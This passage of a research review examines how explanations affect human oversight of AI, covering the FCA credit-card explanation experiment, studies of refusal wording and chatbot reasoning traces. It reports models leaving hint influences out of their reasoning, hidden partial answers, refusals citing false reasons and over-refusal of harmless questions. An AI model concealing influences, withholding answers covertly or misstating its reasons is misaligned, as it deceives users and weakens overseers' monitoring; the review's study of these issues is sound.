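An explanation can also reduce the effort of checking. If the officer needs 15 minutes to search an applicant's file, a check costs £7.50 and isn't worth making in the starting case. If the explanation identifies the bank statement that shows the disputed income, she might check it in two minutes, for £1. A vague explanation, such as "the applicant's finances look weak", wouldn't save her any time.

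The rule predicts that people will check more accurate systems less. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Cachon argues that workers put less effort into inspection as errors become rarer, so employers must pay more to keep them checking. The person checking also often doesn't bear the loss from a missed error. If an error costs the bank £100 and checking for it takes up the officer's lunch break, the check may be worthwhile for the bank but not for her. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, some organisations might even rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

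Each account explains something the other does not. A reaction to fluent writing alone would not easily explain why money changed people's reliance on the AI in the maze studies. The difficulty of checking explains why lay people deferred to the skin-diagnosis AI, since they had little chance of finding its errors. But they deferred less to a bare prediction, which was no easier for them to check, so the text must also have made the AI seem more likely to be right.

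The two accounts are therefore compatible, because people act on what they believe the error rate to be. If a confident explanation persuades the loan officer that the AI is wrong 2% of the time when the real figure is 10%, she will think a check is worth £1 and stop checking after two minutes.

### When explanations do help

The cost account predicts that explanations will help when readers can easily check them against something in front of them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found this pattern with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with help from an AI that got six of them right.

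| LSAT support | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice, so they did more than increase agreement with the AI. Only the group that saw these explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%. Readers could check each step of the argument against the question on the page. Still, the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, and with only 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

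The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw a text or heat-map explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation.

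In another puzzle experiment, with 100 people, those who read language-model text corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5%. The difference was not quite statistically significant. SmarterArticles notes that Cohen and colleagues originally titled their paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. They dropped that claim in an August 2026 revision.

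A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check than a written account of an argument, because the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. This probably explains some of the difference in results between the tasks, but the experiments also used different AI models and different explanations, which may also have contributed.

Confirming that an explanation is true isn't enough if it has little bearing on whether the answer is right, as with the lay reader who confirmed that a harmless mole was asymmetrical. Readers can also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which people were 4.5 points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of details relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. Explanations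 can therefore reduce agreement with the AI as well as increase it.

Xu and colleagues suggest showing lay people similar images instead of persuasive text, because images encourage comparison. Their results only modestly support this. When the AI was wrong, similar images harmed people's decisions less than text did, but slightly more than the prediction alone.

Another option is to tell readers how uncertain the model is. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that the value of this depends on the task, since showing probabilities led to the best average results on the puzzles but the lowest accuracy on the LSAT. People may also fail to use the information. The researchers tested a rule on the puzzle data that used the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who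 saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The score was calculated afterwards from the same people's answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new answers.

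## Which kinds of explanation help people notice a wrong decision about them?

People usually notice when a lender has used a wrong fact about them, and the kind of explanation makes little difference. They are worse at noticing when the lender's reasoning was bad, and explaining that reasoning in more detail can make them even worse at it. The main evidence comes from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its researchers put people in the applicant's position, whereas most experiments on AI explanations ask people to judge someone else's case with an AI's help.

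### The FCA's credit card experiment

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each person saw five applications in random order, each with the applicant's profile, the lender's decision and an explanation, and had to accept or challenge each decision. The researchers warned participants that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and paid them for each right answer.

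They assigned each participant at random to one of four explanations, all set out as tables in simple language.

| Explanation | Facts listed | Importance and effect of each fact | Average applicant and source of data | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centric | All six available to the algorithm | No | Yes | No |
| Features-based | Only those the algorithm used | Yes | No | No |
| Combined | Only those the algorithm used | Yes | Yes | No |
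| Combined with rule | Only those the algorithm used | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The decisions came from a small decision tree, which the researchers built from real credit records to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It correctly accepted one applicant and correctly refused another. It wrongly refused the other three, each because of a different error:

- **Wrong data:** the algorithm counted a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
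- **Too much weight on one fact:** a single debt collection account decided the case, although the applicant earned £180,000 a year and had an otherwise good record.
- **A relevant fact ignored:** the algorithm took no account of the applicant's income of £280,000.

Participants could find the wrong data by comparing the explanation with the profile. They had nothing to compare for the other two errors, so they had to judge whether the refusal made sense.

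The table below shows how often people judged each decision correctly with the data-centric explanation, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored. The last two rows show what people thought of the explanations.

| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
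| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant fact ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Called the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The people who saw the rule were the most likely to think they had enough information, and they made the worst decisions. About 85% of them correctly identified which fact mattered most to the algorithm, compared with 67% of the data-centric group. But only about a third knew that the algorithm just flagged risky applications for a person to review, compared with 46% of the data-centric group.

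The rule caused only part of the drop in detection. The last two groups saw explanations that differed only in whether they included the rule, so comparing them shows its separate effect. Adding the rule lowered detection by 12 points when the algorithm gave one fact too much weight, but by only 5 points when it ignored the applicant's income. Most of the 20-point drop in the income case was already present in the group that didn't see the rule.

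A likely reason is that the other three explanations left income out. The data-centric table listed the applicant's income of £280,000 beside an average of £43,166, which made the refusal look odd. The others accurately reflected the algorithm by listing only the facts it had used, so they omitted the one fact that would have exposed its mistake. Participants could still find the income in the profile, but these explanations did not direct them to it.

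### Why a stated rule can hide a bad one

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages that participants read. The applicant with the single debt collection account had no late payments, had paid off all existing credit, was using 11% of the credit limit and earned more than four times the average. The data-centric explanation listed all of this in a table. A reader would find one bad entry among several good ones, and might well wonder why the lender had refused.

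The explanation with the rule had one row, for the debt collection account, and below it a rule to reject the application if the number of such accounts in the last 24 months is greater than 0.5. A reader can confirm in a few seconds that the applicant has one such account and that the rule therefore leads to refusal. The matter then seems settled, although the reader has not considered whether one debt should outweigh everything else in the record.

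The applicant with the wrong data received exactly the same explanation and refusal, but 93% of people challenged that decision, compared with 59% in the single-debt case. Only the profiles differed. The profile of the applicant with the wrong data showed no debt collection accounts, so checking the rule against it revealed the error. In the single-debt case, the profile listed the account, so the same check made a bad decision look right.

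One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses is that *confirmatory information* about the algorithm's logic may lead people to ask whether the lender followed the rule instead of whether the rule is sound. This would also explain why people felt more confident, since they had a definite procedure to follow and it gave them an answer.

The other hypothesis, *salience of errors*, is that a mistake is easier to see when there is less to read. In the wrong-data case, the data-centric table had six rows and the others had one, which may be why the features-based and combined explanations did slightly better. Adding the rule gave people more to read and cancelled the gain. But this hypothesis accounts for only a two-point difference. If length were the main problem, the data-centric table should also have done badly on the other two errors, but it did best on both.

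The researchers describe both hypotheses as speculative because they did not design the experiment to test them. The experiment also cannot show how much of the harm came from omitting unused facts and how much from labelling the remaining ones "most important". Separating the two would require an explanation that lists all the facts and marks the ones the algorithm used, which none of the four explanations did.

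*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes something similar. The method pairs an explanation with a second one, chosen to correct the misunderstandings the first is likely to cause. For the single-debt applicant, the second explanation might be that the algorithm did not consider income or repayment history.

Such misunderstandings are common even with simple explanations. Researchers who compared four types of explanation found that feature importance was among the easiest to understand but also especially easy to misread, because people drew conclusions about things it did not cover. People's confidence was about right for what the explanation did convey, but too high for the rest.

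### How far the FCA's result reaches

Every group in the experiment received an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision when they knew nothing about how the lender had made it. As a result, the experiment can rank the four explanations but can't show that any of them is better than a bare refusal. The data-centric explanation, which ranked first, explains the least about the algorithm and mostly shows people their own data.

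Three of the four refusals were wrong, so someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading further would have scored 80%, almost as high as the data-centric group and higher than the group with the rule, which scored about 75%. The one correct refusal was also easy to recognise, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts, a low income and a nearly exhausted credit limit. The data-centric group may therefore have been better at recognising bad refusals, or just readier to challenge any refusal that was not obvious. Including a borderline applicant whom the lender was right to refuse would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

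The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it disagreed with their own prediction of who would miss a payment. In the income case, whether the refusal was wrong is debatable. The applicant earned £280,000 but had a late payment, was using 80% of the credit limit and had paid off only 2% of the credit. A real lender might also have refused, so participants who accepted the decision were not necessarily careless. Each error also appeared in only one application, so we can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the details of that applicant.

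These problems matter more for the percentages themselves than for the comparison between groups. Everyone judged the same five applications, who saw which explanation was random, and differences of 12 to 20 points among thousands of people are far too large to be due to chance. We don't know whether the differences would be as large for a mortgage, a more complicated model or a person's own money, and Belton and colleagues warn that their findings may be specific to this design.

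### Weights, rules and counterfactuals, as text or as graphics

The FCA used tables for every explanation, so it could not test whether a chart would have worked better. Other researchers varied both the kind of explanation and its form in a study of 280 people recruited online. Half were given a model that predicted obesity, and half were given one that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw feature importance, a decision rule or a counterfactual, either as a bulleted list or as a bar graphic, with 20 people in each combination.

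Each participant made four predictions. After each one, they saw the model's answer and explanation, selected the facts they thought the model had used, and could then change their prediction. The researchers compared the selected facts with those in the explanation, using two measures. *Precision* is the share of the participant's selections that were in the explanation, and *recall* is the share of the explanation's facts that the participant selected. If an explanation includes age and exercise, and a participant selects age, diet and transport, precision is one in three and recall is one in two.

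Rules did best. In the obesity task, median precision was 0.9 with rules and above 0.5 with feature importance, but only about 0.3 with counterfactuals, much the same as with no explanation. The score is somewhat unfair to counterfactuals, as the researchers acknowledge, because facts that a counterfactual doesn't mention may also have mattered. A reader who selects diet when the counterfactual doesn't mention it loses precision but may be right about the model.

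The choice between text and graphics had smaller and less consistent effects. In the obesity task, people who read text recalled more of the facts in feature-importance explanations and rules, while graphics worked better for counterfactuals. Graphics also made people more confident in their predictions. For rules and counterfactuals, the format people understood better also led fewer of them to adopt the model's answer, but this result comes from groups of 20 and did not appear in the reoffending task. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their precision or recall in either task.

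Designers can present the same kind of explanation in several graphics. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues contrast the ordinary bar chart with more advanced plots, which also show how the separate contributions add up to the final score. The extra information may make these plots harder to read.

Rules did well in this test because people had to identify what the model had used, but they do less well on other tasks. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier study in which people with a set of rules could predict a system's decisions accurately, quickly and with little effort. When they had only the same rules to work out what would have changed a decision, they were slower and less accurate, and found the task harder. The FCA's participants had an even harder task, because they had to judge whether the decision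 was right. High precision doesn't show that people can do this, because someone could select exactly the facts the model used without noticing that it should have used others.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations help them. Cau and Spano (2025) report in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* that counterfactuals in their earlier loan study improved accuracy when the AI was right, even though participants rated them harder to understand. Feature importance was more familiar but brought no significant improvement. In that earlier study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants praised rules as useful and easy to follow. Eight said feature importance was helpful, but one of those eight wanted to know where the weights came from. People in the obesity and reoffending experiment similarly complained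 that they could see which facts had counted but not why those facts should count.

The best form of explanation may also depend on the reader. Cau and Spano reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications, comparing feature importance for the individual case with rules or more general accounts of the model. When the AI was wrong and unsure, feature importance made people who do not enjoy hard thinking less likely to copy the mistake, but made people who do enjoy it more likely to. The finding is based on 133 decisions and was only just statistically significant, so designing different letters for different personalities would be premature.

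### Dashboards, chatbots and the illusion of explanatory depth

If no single explanation answers every question, a lender could offer several and let people choose. He and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment with 306 people. The five tabs of their dashboard showed how each fact affects predictions in general, feature importance for the applicant, a counterfactual, the new result when people altered the profile, and the model's path through a decision tree.

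The chatbots offered the same five explanations in conversation. In the basic version, people chose questions from buttons and menus. The second version also prompted people to examine how the model treated the three facts they had named as most important. In the third, people could type any question, and GPT-4 chose a suitable explanation and described it in words.

Four interfaces that let people question a decision from several sides, a dashboard and a set of chatbots, mainly made them more willing to defer to the AI rather than better at finding its errors. Participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 31% of the time without explanations, and 57% or 58% of the time with the dashboard or any of the chatbots. Having participants compare the model's reasons with their own made no significant difference to trust or appropriate reliance.

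He and colleagues attribute the overreliance they found to an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. Someone who has looked at five charts, or received fluent answers to every question, may feel that they have examined the model thoroughly. In their exploratory analysis, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to overrely more. The GPT-4 group, which overrelied most, also had the weakest grasp of which facts mattered to the model.

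The experiment did not measure the illusion of understanding, so it remains an interpretation. A direct test would ask people to rate their understanding, explain how the model would treat a new applicant, and then rate their understanding again. If the ratings fell, people would have discovered that they understood less than they thought. Other causes are also possible, since people inclined to trust machines may both report more understanding and follow more advice, and the GPT-4 sessions were long enough to tire participants.

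The FCA's results look similar, because people given more detailed explanations were more confident and less accurate. But most of them had learned something true about the algorithm. They wrongly assumed this was enough to judge the decision, which is a different error from overestimating how much they had learned.

### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Each message in the FCA's experiment invited the applicant to challenge the decision but said the lender would reconsider only for "a valid, appropriate reason", which the message did not define. Whatever explanation the law may entitle them to, applicants in this position need information to support a challenge, and which information they need depends on the argument they want to make.

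| The applicant's argument | What they need to see | Form that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a fact wrong" | The value the lender used and where it came from | List of data with sources |
| "You ignored something relevant" | What the lender knew but did not use | Full list of data, with the used facts marked |
| "You gave one fact too much weight" | The weight of that fact, beside the rest of the record | Feature importance with the full list |
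| "You broke your own rule" | The rule | Decision rule |

The FCA's evidence supports the first row most clearly, because over 90% of people in every group spotted the wrong data. The features-based explanation helped people notice the error as well as any other, but it left out where the data came from. An applicant who wants a false debt removed also has to know that the lender got the information from a credit reporting agency.

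For the second and third arguments, the data-centric list did best of the four. But people still couldn't tell from it what the algorithm had ignored, and only half of them challenged the refusal that disregarded the applicant's income. A full list that marked the facts the algorithm used would show this. The marks might also weaken the list's advantage by drawing people's attention back to the algorithm's logic, so a lender should test the marked list before adopting it.

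A decision rule has the narrower use of showing whether the lender applied its policy correctly. A lawyer or consumer group could also use it to challenge the policy itself, but most applicants are not in a position to do so, and the FCA's participants accepted a bad policy more often when they could see it.

Counterfactuals are better suited to applying again than to contesting the decision. "We would have accepted you with no debt collection accounts" shows the single-debt applicant what would have to change, but assumes that the account should have been decisive. It could still expose wrong data, since an applicant who never had such an account would object. Researchers tested different forms of counterfactual on 252 lay people and found that giving a region of acceptable values, rather than a single point, led to better understanding and made people more confident in their answers. For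 someone reapplying, learning that any income from £45,000 to £60,000 would be accepted is more useful than learning only that £45,000 would.

To challenge a decision, the FCA's participants only had to select that option and pick a reason from a list. A real applicant has to find the reason, put it into words and persuade a credit officer, who may have read the same explanation and checked the same rule.

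## How should a model explain a refusal?

A model that declines a request should make clear that it is declining and what it has left out. For ordinary requests, it should also give a short reason that the user can correct. Users prefer refusals that include a reason, but they most like refusals that they can hardly recognize as refusals. Their ratings are therefore a poor guide to how a model should word a refusal.

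### What a refusal can contain

Developers train language models to decline requests that could lead to harm, and some add separate filters that block a request or a reply. The user sees only the text that comes back. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested refusals of questions that could be innocent or not, such as "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" The person asking might want to help a relative recover family messages or to expose someone else's private conversations. The table shows some ways a model could reply.

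| Reply | Example | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Guess what was wrong |
| Cited rule | "My guidelines don't let me help people access private data." | Look up the rule |
| Reason | "I can't help, because these methods can expose someone's private conversations." | Correct the assumption |
| Alternative | "I can't explain recovery, but I can show you how to back up a phone." | Take the offer or look elsewhere |
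| Hidden partial answer | "Recovery depends on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed." | Perhaps nothing, because the reply seems complete |
| Open partial answer | "On your own phone, check the recently deleted folder and your backups. I won't explain how to get into someone else's." | Use the answer, and know what is missing |

The hidden and open partial answers could hold back the same information, but only the open one tells the user that anything is missing.

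### What users prefer

In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues studied the wording of refusals. They found that people often considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or directed them elsewhere, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline requests.

Zheng and colleagues adapted three of Wester's styles (the bare refusal, the reason and the alternative) and added the hidden partial answer. They recruited 480 people in the US, who each asked each of four chatbots two questions. The researchers gave each person an innocent motive for one question and a harmful motive for the other. Half the participants received full answers to the innocent questions and refusals of the harmful ones, and the other half received the reverse. The table gives the average ratings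 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Seemed ethically appropriate | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Hidden partial answer | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Reason | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Alternative | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Adding a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but only slightly less frustrating. People rated the hidden partial answer about as transparent as the refusal with a reason, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o, which wrote the replies, to make it vague and never to mention refusing. But they rated it 1.3 points below the full answer for how far it complied with the request, compared with 3.1 to 4.2 points below for the other refusals.

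Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers as a way to combine safety with a good experience, but their participants' ratings give little support for the claim about safety. A participant's motive had almost no effect on how ethically appropriate a reply seemed, so people approved of full answers even when they were playing someone with a harmful purpose. Refusals also annoyed participants playing someone with harmful motives more than those playing someone with innocent ones. A developer who followed these ratings would therefore help everyone, including people who intend harm.

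The questions probably also made people's dislike of refusals seem stronger than it is. They included "How do vaccines work?" and one about the benefits of a balanced diet. No reason could justify refusing these, and a general answer may be all the user wanted.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals for lack of knowledge, which are less contentious than refusals under a rule. Each of the 599 participants read 18 questions with prepared replies, of which none, two or four were refusals. Some refusals gave a reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that it had found conflicting information.

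When a system refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Giving a reason may make occasional refusals more acceptable, but it helps much less when a system keeps refusing.

The reasons Nahar and colleagues gave for refusals were untrue. They had a verified answer to every question and rotated the refusals among the questions, so no search had failed to find one. In Zheng's experiment, GPT-4o wrote the reasons on request, and they did not explain any actual decision to refuse. Both experiments therefore show that people like being given a reason, whether or not it is faithful. Neither tested whether people understood the reason or could act on it.

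Nahar and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Refusing did not make the AI more credible, since people considered its other answers no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused.

### What happened when Reddit moderators gave reasons

Research on content moderation has studied both how people feel about a refusal and what they do afterwards. On Reddit, a site made up of many discussion communities, moderators can remove a post with or without an explanation. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million posts to link these explanations to users' later posts and removals. Many of the explanations taught users the community's norms. According to *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), users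 who received explanations tended to write more acceptable posts in that community afterwards.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

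Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain removals more often to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, and communities that explain their decisions may be better run in other ways. The kind of explanation may also matter. *Who, Why, and How*, which covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, criticises earlier research for treating all moderation as the same, regardless of who moderated a post, what was wrong with it and how the message was worded.

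The Reddit results are still the best evidence that giving a reason can change behaviour, but they may not apply to AI assistants. A Reddit user who learns a rule and follows it has done what the moderators wanted, whereas a chatbot user who learns why the model refused may supply a missing fact or invent one. Someone who replies "it's my own phone" could be doing either, so a developer that counted successful second attempts would not know which one the explanation had encouraged.

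### What developers ask of refusals

Anthropic tells its Claude models to make it clear when they are declining all or part of a task, but a model may withhold its reasons if it judges that prudent. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, compares this role to that of a "transparent conscientious objector". If Claude helps only in part, it must either do its best or show where it is falling short.

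Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should not give a watered-down version of a task without telling the user, which rules out the hidden partial answer that Zheng's participants liked. They count deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a breach of honesty. They also object to refusals that cite very unlikely harms, assume bad intentions or lecture people who have not asked for moral guidance.

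OpenAI has moved away from having its models either answer fully or refuse outright. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which it published in August 2025, describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety limits allow. The example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a celebration or building explosives. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) accordingly told them to follow instructions except in certain categories requiring "refusal or safe completion".

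OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the new version around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in practice. A safe completion that omits the dangerous part of an answer can meet the honesty standard if it discloses the omission. Otherwise, it hides from the user that the answer is partial.

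Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom gave partial answers without saying they were partial. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked such answers last among the refusals. The researchers treat this as a gap between training and what users want. But an honest developer may want reward models to mark down evasive answers.

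### Why a cited rule may not be the cause

A model can refuse without looking up any rule. Training teaches it to decline certain requests and to word refusals in certain ways, but the explanation it gives may not match the cause of the refusal. Under Anthropic's approach, many refusals have no single rule to cite, because Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. A business that builds a product on Claude can also tell it not to answer certain questions. If the model then cites safety as the reason, it misleads the user about what was a commercial decision.

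*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 11 patterns of internal activity, called directions, that make a model refuse. The researchers strengthened one direction at a time and tested the model on 25 harmful requests that it already refused. Another language model then sorted the replies by the reason given for refusing. Strengthening some directions led to more refusals on ethical grounds, while strengthening others led the model to say it was unable to act or to treat the request as unclear.

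The reason a model gives for refusing can change while the refusal stays the same. The researchers had to interfere with the model to produce this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often the stated reason differs from the actual cause in ordinary use.

A user can first check whether the cited rule exists and covers the request. Changing the request is then a better test than asking the model whether it gave the real reason, because the model's answer is just more generated text. If a rule about other people's privacy caused the refusal, rewording the request without changing its meaning should make little difference. The table shows invented results for a developer who sends each version 100 times.

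| Version of the request | If privacy were the cause | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Recover deleted messages from a phone | – | 80 |
| Restore erased texts on a phone | About 80 | 10 |
| Recover deleted messages from my own phone | Fewer than 80 | 75 |

The second version raises the same privacy problem as the first, so the drop to 10 suggests that the model was reacting to particular words. The third result is harder to interpret because the model may have ignored who owned the phone, or it may have taken privacy into account but discounted what the user said. One user trying each version once would learn much less, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

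### When the aims conflict

In everyday cases, explaining a refusal honestly conflicts with safety less than developers might fear. If a model says it won't help people read others' messages, a snoop learns little, since anyone could think of claiming to own the phone. A detailed reason for refusing a request about making a weapon might reveal which step the model considers dangerous, so a bare refusal makes sense there. But if developers let models withhold reasons routinely, users with innocent requests can't find out what the model wrongly assumed and correct it.

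A model can give a reason without lecturing by talking about the request instead of the person. "These methods also work on other people's phones" is shorter and less insulting than a paragraph about respecting privacy, and it helps the user see what further information would help.

Supplying that fact is often the only way to contest the refusal. A refused loan applicant can at least talk to a credit officer, while a chatbot user usually has to argue with the model that refused. Contesting the rule itself is harder still. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites work by Pattison and colleagues (2026) on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. A developer could let users report wrong refusals to its staff, who would need to know what had actually triggered them.

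For the phone question, the open partial answer serves these aims best. It helps the relative, withholds what the snoop needs, accuses nobody and makes clear that something is missing. Neither Zheng's experiment nor Nahar's tested it. The closest style in Zheng's experiment was the alternative, which offered help with a related topic instead of part of what the user had asked for. It scored 2.8 for satisfaction, against 4.1 for the hidden partial answer. Researchers could measure how candour affects satisfaction by giving people the same partial answer with and without a sentence about what is missing. They would also need to ask whether people knew what the model had withheld, because the sentence could leave users better informed even if it made them less satisfied.

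## Does showing a language model's reasoning help people find its mistakes?

Showing a language model's reasoning usually makes people trust it or agree with it more, without making them better at finding its mistakes. Readers catch some flaws, especially contradictions and invented details, but often miss gaps in the argument. In the most favourable result, radiologists made better diagnoses when they saw step-by-step explanations, but they followed the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who saw little or no explanation.

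### What users see

Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether to approve an applicant. She might see the model's full reasoning trace, including false starts and revisions, a summary of that trace, or an explanation the model wrote after reaching an answer. All three can look like an account of how the model reached that answer.

The company that develops a model decides whether users see the full reasoning trace or a summary. According to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026), OpenAI offers summaries and hides the full trace, while software developers who use Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GLM-5.3 can read the reasoning text itself.

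Even a full trace can leave out what drove the answer. Developers have models reason in steps because it improves the answers, and a model can benefit from this without mentioning everything that influenced it. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes a 2025 test in which researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, which often left them out of their reasoning. Newer models may behave differently. Conklin and North, writing in late 2026, still warn that traces can omit influences, and say that researchers need to test, for each model and task, how far a trace can be used for monitoring.

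If the applicant's college influenced the model's answer but the trace never mentions it, the officer can't learn that from the trace. But she can find a mistake in the trace, such as a wrong total for the applicant's debts, whether or not it decided the answer. The experiments below mostly concern mistakes that a careful reader could find, so they don't depend on the reasoning being faithful.

Many users assume that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine treated its explanations as at least partly such a description, often because the explanations had numbered steps or cited sources. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

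### Reasoning compared with a bare answer

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logic questions and an AI's answers, five of which were right. One group saw only the answers, another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third had to read the full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Answer with summary | Full trace first |
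|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of ten | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The summary raised trust, but contrary to the researchers' predictions, no form of reasoning improved people's answers, and summaries did not help people judge their own performance. People in every group thought they had got about eight questions right, and on a 100-point scale they were only five to seven points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

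The poor result for full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the first two groups, but its full traces aren't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third. They chose questions on which the two models scored the same, but the smaller model's traces may have been unusually hard to follow. People in the third group could also answer without ever pressing the button. Any of these differences could explain the lower score.

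In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, by contrast, a language model's explanations greatly improved accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues had about nine times as many people in each group, so the size of the benefit in Cohen and colleagues' experiment is doubtful. But the two studies also used different texts, and a summary of how a model worked through a problem may give readers less to check than an explanation of why one option is right and the others are wrong.

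In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 as the hardest to understand and the most frustrating of the texts they saw, although those traces were the most useful for training other models. Summaries of the same traces, and explanations written afterwards, seemed to them clearer and more faithful. A summary can't report more of a model's reasoning than the trace it condenses, so the participants were probably mistaking clarity for faithfulness.

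In another experiment, people could not check the AI's answers themselves. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made them accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Only a display of arguments both for and against the AI's answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

Overseers often know things the AI has no access to. For example, a loan officer may have met the applicant. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading the AI's reasoning.

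The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had the same two scores, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other scores in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score.

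A third of participants saw only the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. The others saw either one line of reasoning or three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
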